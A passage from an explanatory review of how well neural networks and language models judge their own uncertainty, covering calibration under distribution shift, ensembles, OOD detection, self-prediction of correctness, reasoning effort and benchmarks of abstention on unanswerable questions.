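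The researchers checked each step in networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers became weaker and overlapped less with the main directions of the weights. They also calculated that if the signal at a late layer were zero, the network's output would be close to the optimal constant. Their proof for a simplified network shows that outputs become small if activations fall outside a narrow set of directions, but the idea that unfamiliar inputs move activations outside those directions is a hypothesis that only experiments can test.

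The mechanism also explains how both results can be true. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by 100 multiplies every score by 100. Suppose a familiar photograph produces a gap of 5 between two categories, or 99.3% confidence, and an unfamiliar one loses a fifth of its signal at each of ten layers. About 11% of the signal is left, so the gap is 0.54 and confidence is 63%. Making every pixel of the unfamiliar photograph 100 times brighter would increase the gap to 54, and the network would be practically certain. Real images do not get that bright, and Kang and colleagues assume in their theory that inputs have a limited size.

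The researchers tested the drift on eight datasets. The unfamiliar data included sketches and artistic renditions of everyday objects, skin lesions photographed in other countries, and product reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer predictions came to the constant. The evidence from the product reviews is weaker because the researchers kept only reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model is often less confident about those anyway.

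Some of the networks predicted a number together with a margin of error, and their margins widened as the shift grew. This is consistent with a move towards the optimal constant, which has a wide margin for these networks. A loss of signal that shrinks outputs towards zero could explain why classifiers become less confident, since small scores always give nearly equal probabilities, but it does not explain the wider margins.

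Adversarial images, which the researchers had altered to fool a digit classifier, were an exception. They produced stronger activations than ordinary digits and moved predictions away from the constant. Another exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding noise raised them and moved them away from it. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise would have acted as strong evidence of old age, which would not make the network less confident.

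A developer can make use of the drift by choosing a loss for which the best constant output is a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With ten equally common categories, always choosing the same category gets an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that has reverted to the constant declines. On four datasets, these networks declined more often as the shift grew and got higher rewards than standard classifiers, which hardly ever declined. The same rewards would fail on the medical scans. Always answering "healthy" would get an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5, so the network would default to "healthy" instead of declining. Declining would become the default only if the penalty for a mistake exceeded 9. Language models also have default answers, which depend on what developers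 reward in training.

### Calibration as the shift grows

A fall in confidence is useful only if it keeps up with the fall in accuracy. In a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, confidence usually fell less than accuracy. They corrupted photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five intensities. They also rotated and shifted digits, tested a text classifier on new topics, and scrambled the inputs of a model that predicted clicks on advertisements.

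They compared an unmodified network with several methods for improving its uncertainty. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by a constant that the developer chooses using familiar examples. A constant of 2, for example, reduces a gap of 4 between two scores to 2, which lowers confidence from 98% to 88%. Dropout averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks (here ten) that start from different random weights. A variational Bayesian network learns an approximate probability distribution over its weights and averages predictions over that distribution.

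The table gives the ECE across all the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the corrupted versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
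| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational Bayesian | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |

Calibration worsened with every method as the data shifted further from the training data. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and mild corruptions, but it uses the same constant for every image, so it cannot adjust when images become less familiar. On the scrambled advertising data, its median error was 0.113, worse than the unmodified network's 0.097. Most of the digit classifiers also gave confident answers when shown letters, for which no digit label is correct. This is hard to reconcile with a general drift towards 10% for every digit. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say when the drift occurs or how far it goes.

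Those networks are old and small by current standards, and computer-generated corruptions may not resemble the shifts seen in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. The shifted data included mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples stained by a different protocol, eye scans from other places, and photographs of unfamiliar subtypes of animals and objects. The researchers combined five training methods with ten ways of adjusting a classifier's confidence afterwards.

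One of the simplest and most effective adjustments was to add photographs of textures, about one for every ten familiar images, to the data the researchers used to choose the constant for temperature scaling. The textures had nothing to do with any of the tasks, but adding them improved calibration under shift, even for medical images. This worked at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

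But better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images. A plausible reason, for temperature scaling, is that a single constant can't lower confidence on unfamiliar images without also lowering it on familiar ones. The model in the earlier example had 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on familiar questions, but 85% confidence and 60% accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Lowering its confidence by 10 points on every question would reduce its overconfidence on the unfamiliar questions from 25 points to 15, but would leave it 10 points underconfident on the familiar ones and no better at telling the two sets apart.

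Training methods that discourage confidence had a similar drawback. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct label a probability slightly below 100%, and entropy regularisation penalises confident predictions. Among networks whose confidence was not adjusted after training, those trained with both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of those seven their ECE was half that of ordinary networks. After adjustment, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training.

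Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers they fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images. In a further test, they traced the gain to the pretraining rather than the size of the networks. However, broad pretraining may have made some of the shifted images less unfamiliar to the classifiers.

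A 2026 method tries to stop training from removing uncertainty that a network already has. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed that calibration was best fairly early in training. Later training raised accuracy only slightly but made the networks much more confident, including on images about which they had been unsure. The method saves a copy of the early network as an anchor, and then trains with two extra penalties:

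loss = cross-entropy + α · KL(early prediction ‖ current prediction) + β · KL(prototype prediction ‖ current prediction)

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and α and β set the strength of the penalties. The prototype prediction depends on how close an image is, in the early network's representation, to the average image of each category. An image near the border between two categories should therefore keep a prediction split between them.

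On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced ECE from 0.034 to 0.005 with almost no change in accuracy. On the more difficult CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it reduced ECE from 0.092 to 0.013. On corrupted versions of both, its error was lower than that of most competing methods at every level of corruption.

Anchoring made the network much better calibrated on familiar images but hardly better at noticing that an image belonged to none of its categories. Xie and colleagues tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 could separate its images from those of CIFAR-100. The AUROC, here the chance that a familiar image ranks above an unfamiliar one, rose only from 0.874 to 0.892 with anchoring. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the ordinary network also accepted 61% of the unfamiliar ones, and the network with anchoring accepted 60%. The researchers do not list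 ensembles among the methods they compare, so it is unclear whether anchoring would beat them.

### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ensemble can detect unfamiliar images in a way that a single adjusted network cannot, because its members may disagree about them. Suppose three networks each give a familiar photograph a 95% chance of being a dog, so the average is 95%. For a strange photograph, they might give 95%, 90% and 10%, which averages 65%. Training pushes the networks to agree on familiar images, but where the training examples give little guidance, networks with different starting points can reach different answers. If all three have learned the same misleading cue, they will make the same mistake and the average will stay high.

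In the 2019 benchmark, ensembles did best on most measures, and combining about five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the gain did not come from size alone. But on a genetics task that tested classifiers on 60 new classes of bacteria as well as the ten they were trained on, even the best method was right in fewer than 65% of the cases where its confidence was at least 90%.

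Later findings about ensembles conflicted, and some researchers reported that ensembles were no better calibrated than their individual networks. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore tested ensembles of three and found that they improved calibration under shift whichever adjustment they used. Adjusting each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images, but adjusting the average afterwards was often better on familiar ones. The texture photographs, which were very useful for single networks, often made ensembles worse. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. Training and running an ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as a single network.

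Bayesian networks have a stronger theoretical appeal because, in principle, they keep every setting of the weights that fits the data, each with an appropriate probability, so their uncertainty should grow where the data provide little information. The variational version in the 2019 benchmark had mixed results. It was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but had the best Brier score by a wide margin on heavily shifted ones. It did worse than ensembles on CIFAR-10 and performed badly throughout on the advertising data, and the researchers struggled to get it working on ImageNet.

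Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that Bayesian networks could do worse under shift than ordinary ones even when the approximation was far more exact and computationally demanding. Suppose, for example, that a pixel in the corner of a digit image is black (zero) in every training image. Its weight never affects a prediction during training, so the data provide no information about that weight. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks it to zero, while a Bayesian network keeps the full range of values that were plausible before training. When noise lights up the corner, the ordinary network ignores it, but the Bayesian network multiplies it by an arbitrary weight in each of its samples, which makes its predictions worse.

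Approximate methods can avoid this problem because they do not represent all of that uncertainty. Roschewitz and colleagues summarise a 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues in which ensembling made networks more robust under shift than any single Bayesian method did.

### Predicting accuracy from average confidence

A classifier's confidence can be informative about a whole dataset even when it is unreliable for single images. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tried to predict how accurate ImageNet classifiers would be on new sets of images without using labels from those sets. They tested 12 kinds of network on six natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames.

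Assuming that accuracy would stay the same on the new images gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using the network's average confidence on those images to estimate accuracy reduced the error to 9.2 points. These estimates were usually too high, which is consistent with confidence falling more slowly than accuracy.

The researchers predicted accuracy better by using the drop in average confidence from its level on familiar images. They first measured how drops in confidence related to drops in accuracy on artificially corrupted images with known labels. When they applied that relation to the natural shifts, the average error in predicted accuracy fell to 5.0 points. In the earlier example, confidence dropped by 5 points and accuracy by 30. If accuracy had fallen six times as fast as confidence on corrupted images, the operator would have predicted the correct accuracy, 60%, from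 the drop in confidence alone. This would work even if the model gave every unfamiliar question the same 85% confidence, although the operator could not then use confidence to tell which answers were wrong.

The method needs enough new images to form an average, so a hospital could use it to detect problems with a new scanner but not with one odd scan. It also assumes that the relation between confidence and accuracy is the same for natural shifts as for artificial ones. That assumption failed on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that its creators chose because ImageNet classifiers misclassify them. The networks' accuracy was 87 points lower on average on this set, and the method's prediction was off by 39 points. Learning the relation from natural shifts instead reduced the error to 29 points, which is still too large for deciding whether to rely on a classifier.

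### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Many OOD detectors use a classifier's confidence, or its internal representation of an image, to decide whether the image came from outside the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that neither was made for this purpose. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that distinguish them. If an aeroplane has some of those features, the classifier may confidently label it a cat. It may also be unsure about an ordinary photograph of a small dog that looks like a cat. A detector based on confidence would then accept the aeroplane and flag the dog as OOD.

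Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not be enough to decide whether to trust an answer, because a model can be right about an unusual input. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs labels 80 of 100 sketches correctly. A perfect detector would flag all 100, and an operator who declined every flagged image would lose 80 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. Kang and colleagues note a related limitation of their measure of unfamiliarity. If a test set contains only one kind of image from the training data, a classifier can easily distinguish the two sets, even though the network may perform well on both.

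Results from Guillory and colleagues are evidence that this matters in practice. They also tried to predict accuracy from standard measures of the distance between two sets of images. When they learned the relation between distance and accuracy on some artificial corruptions and tested it on others, one of these measures predicted accuracy as well as the drop in confidence did. On natural shifts, none of them predicted accuracy better than average confidence. Measures based on how easily a classifier could tell the two sets apart did little better than assuming that accuracy had not changed.

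OOD detection can still be useful as a separate safeguard. No available label is right for the aeroplane, so the system needs to recognise that it is neither a cat nor a dog. A large difference from the training data can also warn an operator that nobody has checked the model's accuracy on such images, even if that accuracy turns out to be good. The problem is using one score for both purposes, and it recurs when game-playing agents use OOD detectors to decide when to ask for help.

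## Do language models know which questions they can answer?

Without access to the pretraining text, researchers can rarely measure how unfamiliar a question is to a language model. Most studies therefore check instead whether models are more confident on questions they get right than on those they get wrong.

### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an influential early test at the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know", meaning the chance that the model will answer a given question correctly. The model produces this number from the question alone, before it has written an answer. The training worked like this:

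1. The researchers took a question from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and had the model answer it 30 times. The model chose its words partly at random, so its answers could differ.
2. They marked the answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" to the training data and 10 copies labelled "I don't know".
3. They gave the model an extra output, called a value head, which turns the activations at the end of the question into a probability.
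4. They trained the model and the value head together to predict the labels. For this question, the best prediction is 20/30, or 67%.

The largest model (52 billion parameters) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The researchers then tested it on arithmetic, writing short Python functions, completing stories and solving mathematical word problems. All four tasks were out-of-distribution relative to the P(IK) training data, though not necessarily to the pretraining text, about 10% of which was code. For comparison, the researchers trained another version on every task except the word problems.

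| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

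The trivia-trained model kept some ability to rank questions on every other task, but its calibration did not carry over. On arithmetic, its ranking was excellent and nearly as good as after training on arithmetic, but its Brier score was more than four times as high (worse). On story completion, it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

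The model was usually underconfident on the new tasks, giving a P(IK) that was too low. But this may not hold in general. When the researchers trained on four tasks instead of one, calibration on the word problems improved, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

It is also unclear how far P(IK) measures what a particular model knows, because a model could predict its own success by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Difficulty alone also cannot explain why P(IK) rose when the researchers put a relevant document before a trivia question, although they had trained the model to predict P(IK) only on questions without documents.

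Since these experiments, researchers have tried many other ways of training confidence that carries over to new tasks. The rest of the evidence here concerns models that had no special training for the study.

### Why models are called both calibrated and overconfident

Kadavath and colleagues also tested base models, which have only been pretrained. They listed the possible answers to a question as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that answer. The larger base models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including some they found difficult. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the models gave it too little probability, and both accuracy and calibration got much worse.

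The way base models are trained gives a reason to expect good calibration. In pretraining, the loss is cross-entropy, as it usually is for classifiers, and the correct label is the token that actually came next. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If it gives A a probability of p, its average loss is

−0.7 · ln(p) − 0.3 · ln(1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. At p = 0.99 it is 1.39, because the loss is large in the 30% of cases in which B is right. Pretraining therefore discourages overconfidence, at least on text like the training data.

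Developers turn base models into chat models by fine-tuning them to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that chooses A with probability p then gets an average reward of

0.7 · p + 0.3 · (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 · p

This is highest at p = 1, so the model does best by always choosing A, and its probability for A no longer shows that A is wrong 30% of the time. Real rewards are more complicated, but Kadavath and colleagues likewise attributed the poor calibration of their RLHF models to a collapse towards the most rewarded behaviour. They found that temperature scaling largely repaired the calibration, and that a single temperature of 2.5 worked on three different sets of questions.

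OpenAI saw the same contrast in GPT-4. The base version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the fine-tuned version much less so, as Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) recount in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*. In their own benchmark of up to 20 base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, instruction tuning often pushed nearly all the probability onto one option, whichever option that was. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning had the same effect, though with some developers' models the reasoning itself seemed to counteract it.

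*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models are also remarkably well calibrated on open-ended questions, where they have no lettered options to choose from. It measured confidence by sampling many answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. If seven of ten samples name the same city in different words, the model's confidence in that city is 70%. According to the paper's theory, base models will be well calibrated when they can easily predict, before writing anything, how their answers will be distributed among the possible meanings.

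The claim that language models are calibrated comes mainly from studies of base models, whereas most people use chat models. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 15 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability that each model gave to the letter it chose. Most models gave their chosen letter a probability above 0.95 even on groups of questions where they were right only 60% of the time.

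But the probabilities still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. The best model, GPT-4o, had 87% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.84. The weakest, Falcon 7B, had 29% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.53, hardly better than chance. Across the 15 models, AUROC correlated strongly with accuracy (0.81), but calibration error was almost uncorrelated with it (−0.07). The researchers conclude that if developers keep fine-tuning models in the same way, more capable models should be better at ranking their answers but no better calibrated.

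That forecast is reasonable, but the trend behind it is loose. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both answered about 67% of questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.76. Llama 3.1 models had much lower calibration errors than Llama 3.0 models of similar accuracy, so calibration can improve between versions without a gain in capability. The study did not include base models, many of which would not reliably answer in the required format, so it cannot show how much of the miscalibration came from fine-tuning.

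A ranking is enough to decide when to abstain if someone can choose a threshold. Plaut and colleagues used 20 questions with known answers to choose each model's threshold, then gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer. Abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions from 2.5 to 27.9, and Llama 3.0 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5. GPT-4o, which already made few mistakes, gained only 1.5 points. The 20 questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the experiment does not show whether a threshold would work on unfamiliar questions.

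Studies also disagree because they measure confidence in different ways, so a calibration figure is hard to interpret without knowing the method behind it. Müller and colleagues found that the confidence models stated was biased and only weakly related to correctness, and that the most reliable measure was how often a model repeated an answer across samples. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared token probabilities and stated percentages with hedging words such as "probably", which a separate model converted into a score. The hedging words had the best calibration and discrimination. Model size may explain some of these differences. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) found that token probabilities worked best for smaller models and stated confidence for larger ones, and the models that Müller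 and colleagues tested had at most 70 billion parameters.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern. This preregistered study, whose plan of analysis was set in advance, asked 11 models to state a probability for each answer on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but the gap varied widely between the sets. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where their accuracy was 59%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

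Those question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, that varies only difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and current age, and guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. It should be obvious that a guess about an 80-year-old man will probably be within 20 years of the truth, but probably not within one.

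When guesses had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their real probability of being right was only 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points, while the probability of being right rose by 82.

The table shows the result for some of the models, along with the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which measures the hard-easy effect. If confidence followed difficulty perfectly, the slope would be 0. If a model gave equally high confidence to every question, its overconfidence would rise by one point for every point its chance of being right fell, and the slope would be about 1.

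| Model | Mean stated confidence | Mean real probability | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

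All of these models guessed ages about equally well, so their calibration differed almost entirely because of the confidence they stated. The five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were far better calibrated than the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and real probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

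These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The results are better evidence of how much calibration can differ between models than of how well calibrated current models are. Readers also cannot infer a current model's calibration from its accuracy, given what Plaut and colleagues found.

A model can show the hard-easy effect without being overconfident in general. For example, a model might be right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, but give every answer a confidence of 70% because it cannot tell the two kinds of question apart. If the two kinds are equally common, its overall calibration is perfect, but it is 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. Any confidence signal that responds too weakly to difficulty will have this problem. The problem matters for unfamiliar inputs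 because these are often hard. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern on corrupted photographs, where their confidence fell less than their accuracy.

However, LifeEval is an easier test of this than most real questions. The uncertainty in a stranger's age at death is mostly aleatoric, and the wording of the question reveals how difficult it is. A model that gives the right odds can estimate a known kind of chance, but it may still be overconfident when its training left out something important. The models may also have seen the life tables in training.

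*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports less favourable results from a graduate economics exam, where difficulty is harder to see. Models that rated the difficulty of each problem could identify the very hardest ones, but below that level their ratings were barely related to how often they succeeded. When the researchers added misleading information to the problems, accuracy fell most on those the models had rated as easy. Part of this is unavoidable, since a model that already fails a problem has little accuracy left to lose, but it also means that models could still be misled on problems they had rated as easy.

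Confidence scores can also contradict each other even when average calibration is good. For instance, a person must be at least as likely to have been born in France as in Paris. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tested for inconsistencies of this kind and found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time. Common methods for reducing calibration error did not remove these inconsistencies.

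### Questions in other languages

Translating a question can also make it less familiar to a model without changing its meaning. Models have read far more English than Swahili, so they may know a fact but struggle with a question about it in Swahili. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested models on a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. One model had an accuracy of 47% and an ECE of 0.09 in English, compared with 29% and 0.25 averaged over all the languages. Accuracy fell by 18 points and calibration error rose by 16, roughly as expected if confidence had hardly changed. In Italian, however, the same model was less accurate than in English but slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.06.

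Alfarano and colleagues compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages, some with a great deal of training text and some with very little. The estimates were worse in the languages with little training text, but the gap closed when the models were told to reason in English about questions still written in the original language. This suggests that the models mostly understood the questions, and that their confidence became less reliable when they had to write out their reasoning in a less familiar language. The study measures how well uncertainty estimates work, which is broader than calibration, so it does not show that stated percentages became accurate in every language.

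Sometimes the model misunderstands the question, and its reasoning may reveal this when its answer does not. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which a model's reasoning covered several possible meanings of some Swahili wording and expressed doubt about which was right. The final answer gave a solution confidently, without mentioning this doubt. A user who saw only the answer would not know that the model might have solved a different problem.

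### Does longer reasoning help?

The LifeEval results suggest that reasoning improves calibration, but the models compared also differ in size, age and training. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of reasoning within each model. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and asked for a numerical confidence with each answer.

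As reasoning effort increased, the models became more confident in their wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models find difficult, more reasoning raised accuracy only slightly and made expected calibration error (ECE) considerably worse. This is plausible because thinking for longer can give a model more reasons to believe its first guess about a date it never learned, without helping it work out the correct one.

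On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. ECE also fell on average across all five question sets. A model can become better calibrated overall and still become more confident when it is wrong. Suppose that with little reasoning it gets 50 of 100 questions right, with a confidence of 85% on those and 75% on the others. Its mean confidence is 80%, 30 points above its accuracy. With more reasoning it gets 65 right, with a confidence of 90% on those and 82% on the others. Its mean confidence is now 87%, only 22 points above its accuracy, but its confidence on wrong answers has risen from 75% to 82%, so anyone who receives one has less warning that it is wrong.

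Other findings are also mixed. Müller and colleagues report that in the work on semantic calibration, base models were calibrated when they answered directly or in one sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Michael and colleagues give a reason to distrust token probabilities after reasoning. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, the letter C is almost certain to come next. Its probability then mainly measures agreement with the preceding text, which may be wrong. Stated confidence need not follow the text so closely, which may be why reasoning models could still do well on LifeEval.

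Extra reasoning may be more useful when its purpose is to find mistakes. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning and answer to a fresh session and asked for a new confidence estimate. In one example, the model had guessed with 75% confidence that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961, when the right year was 1969. In the second session, the model noted that the guess rested on vague biographical assumptions and lowered the confidence to 20%. Instructions to look for flaws reduced ECE on average across the three models tested, most of all on SimpleQA, while a neutral request to reconsider raised it slightly. Reviewing the reasoning improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

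## Do language models decline questions that cannot be answered?

Almost all the questions in the calibration studies had a right answer, so a model only had to judge whether it could answer correctly. Users also ask questions that have no answer, or that the model lacks the information to answer. Someone might ask when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, which is by Mark Twain, or ask about an animal that does not exist. Others ask about events after the model's training ended, or leave out a detail that the answer depends on.

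Suppose a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the dog's owner asks a model for the dose without giving the dog's weight. If the model assumes 20 kg, it will correctly calculate 100 mg, which is four times the right dose for a 5 kg dog. Even perfect calibration on dosing questions that include a weight is no evidence that the model will notice when the weight is missing.

UnknownBench was an early attempt, in 2023, to test language models on unanswerable questions.

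### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test that combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions. Its unanswerable questions fall into six kinds. The table gives an example of each kind and shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, declined to answer them.

| Kind of question | Example | Declined |
|---|---|---|
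| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When did Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
| Stale | What is the current audience score of a series' latest season? | 95% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 73% |
| Underspecified context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | 69% |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the tournament? | 82% |

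The researchers made three of the datasets themselves from existing maths and science questions. They deleted everything before the final question and kept the originals as answerable versions. One of the resulting questions asks how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down, but doesn't give the ladder's length or any other speed.

A model got credit for abstaining if it refused outright, asked for a missing detail, corrected a false premise or answered with a clear caveat. Another language model judged whether each reply qualified, and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The judge could see whether abstention was the desired response, which may have biased its verdicts in that direction.

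The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. The researchers also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, but it was close to 100% for most models on most datasets. The models they tested included the following.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
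| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the 8B version, but its recall was only two points higher.

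The researchers measured the effect of each stage of post-training using Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after every stage. The 70B model's recall was 49% before post-training, 57% after training on example answers and 67% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell to 66% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The same stage reduced the 8B model's recall from 53% to 51%. These drops are small. The two reasoning models in the table are much stronger evidence that training for correct answers can harm abstention, because their recall was 20 and 28 points lower than that of the models they were made from.

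Recall also fell on maths and science, the subjects for which developers had trained the reasoning models. Asked about the ladder, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing, tried 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options and chose one. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same or fell. OpenAI's o1 did not follow this pattern. Its recall on graduate-level science questions was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

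A system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision. But the prompt included instructions to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified or contained incorrect assumptions, so it described several of the categories in the test.

Developers have since replaced all of these models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions in six newer pairs of open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions were again worse at abstaining than the ordinary ones, relative to how well they answered.

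*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six frontier models on pictures paired with instructions for a robot. The models declined 41.3% of the time when an instruction named an object that was not in the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when an instruction could refer to more than one object. Higher reasoning effort made GPT 5.4 decline less often.

### Missing knowledge and false premises

AbstentionBench gives a model credit for correcting a false premise. But a model may also deny a true premise because it concerns something that appeared after the model was trained. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) treats such denials as errors. Its benchmark uses the wiki of the computer game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025, with 700 questions that can be answered from those pages and 300 about things whose pages appeared later.

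One question concerns copper horse armour, a later addition to the game. The old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the pages did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without access to the pages, made up a value of 8 points (the real value is 4). Qwen3 32B said that the item was not recognised in the game and therefore gave 0 points.

A model has to judge whether something could exist without its knowing in order to choose correctly between denying a question's premise and admitting ignorance. It can answer that leopards have no wings, but it should not tell a player that copper horse armour does not exist, because the game could include that item without the model knowing.

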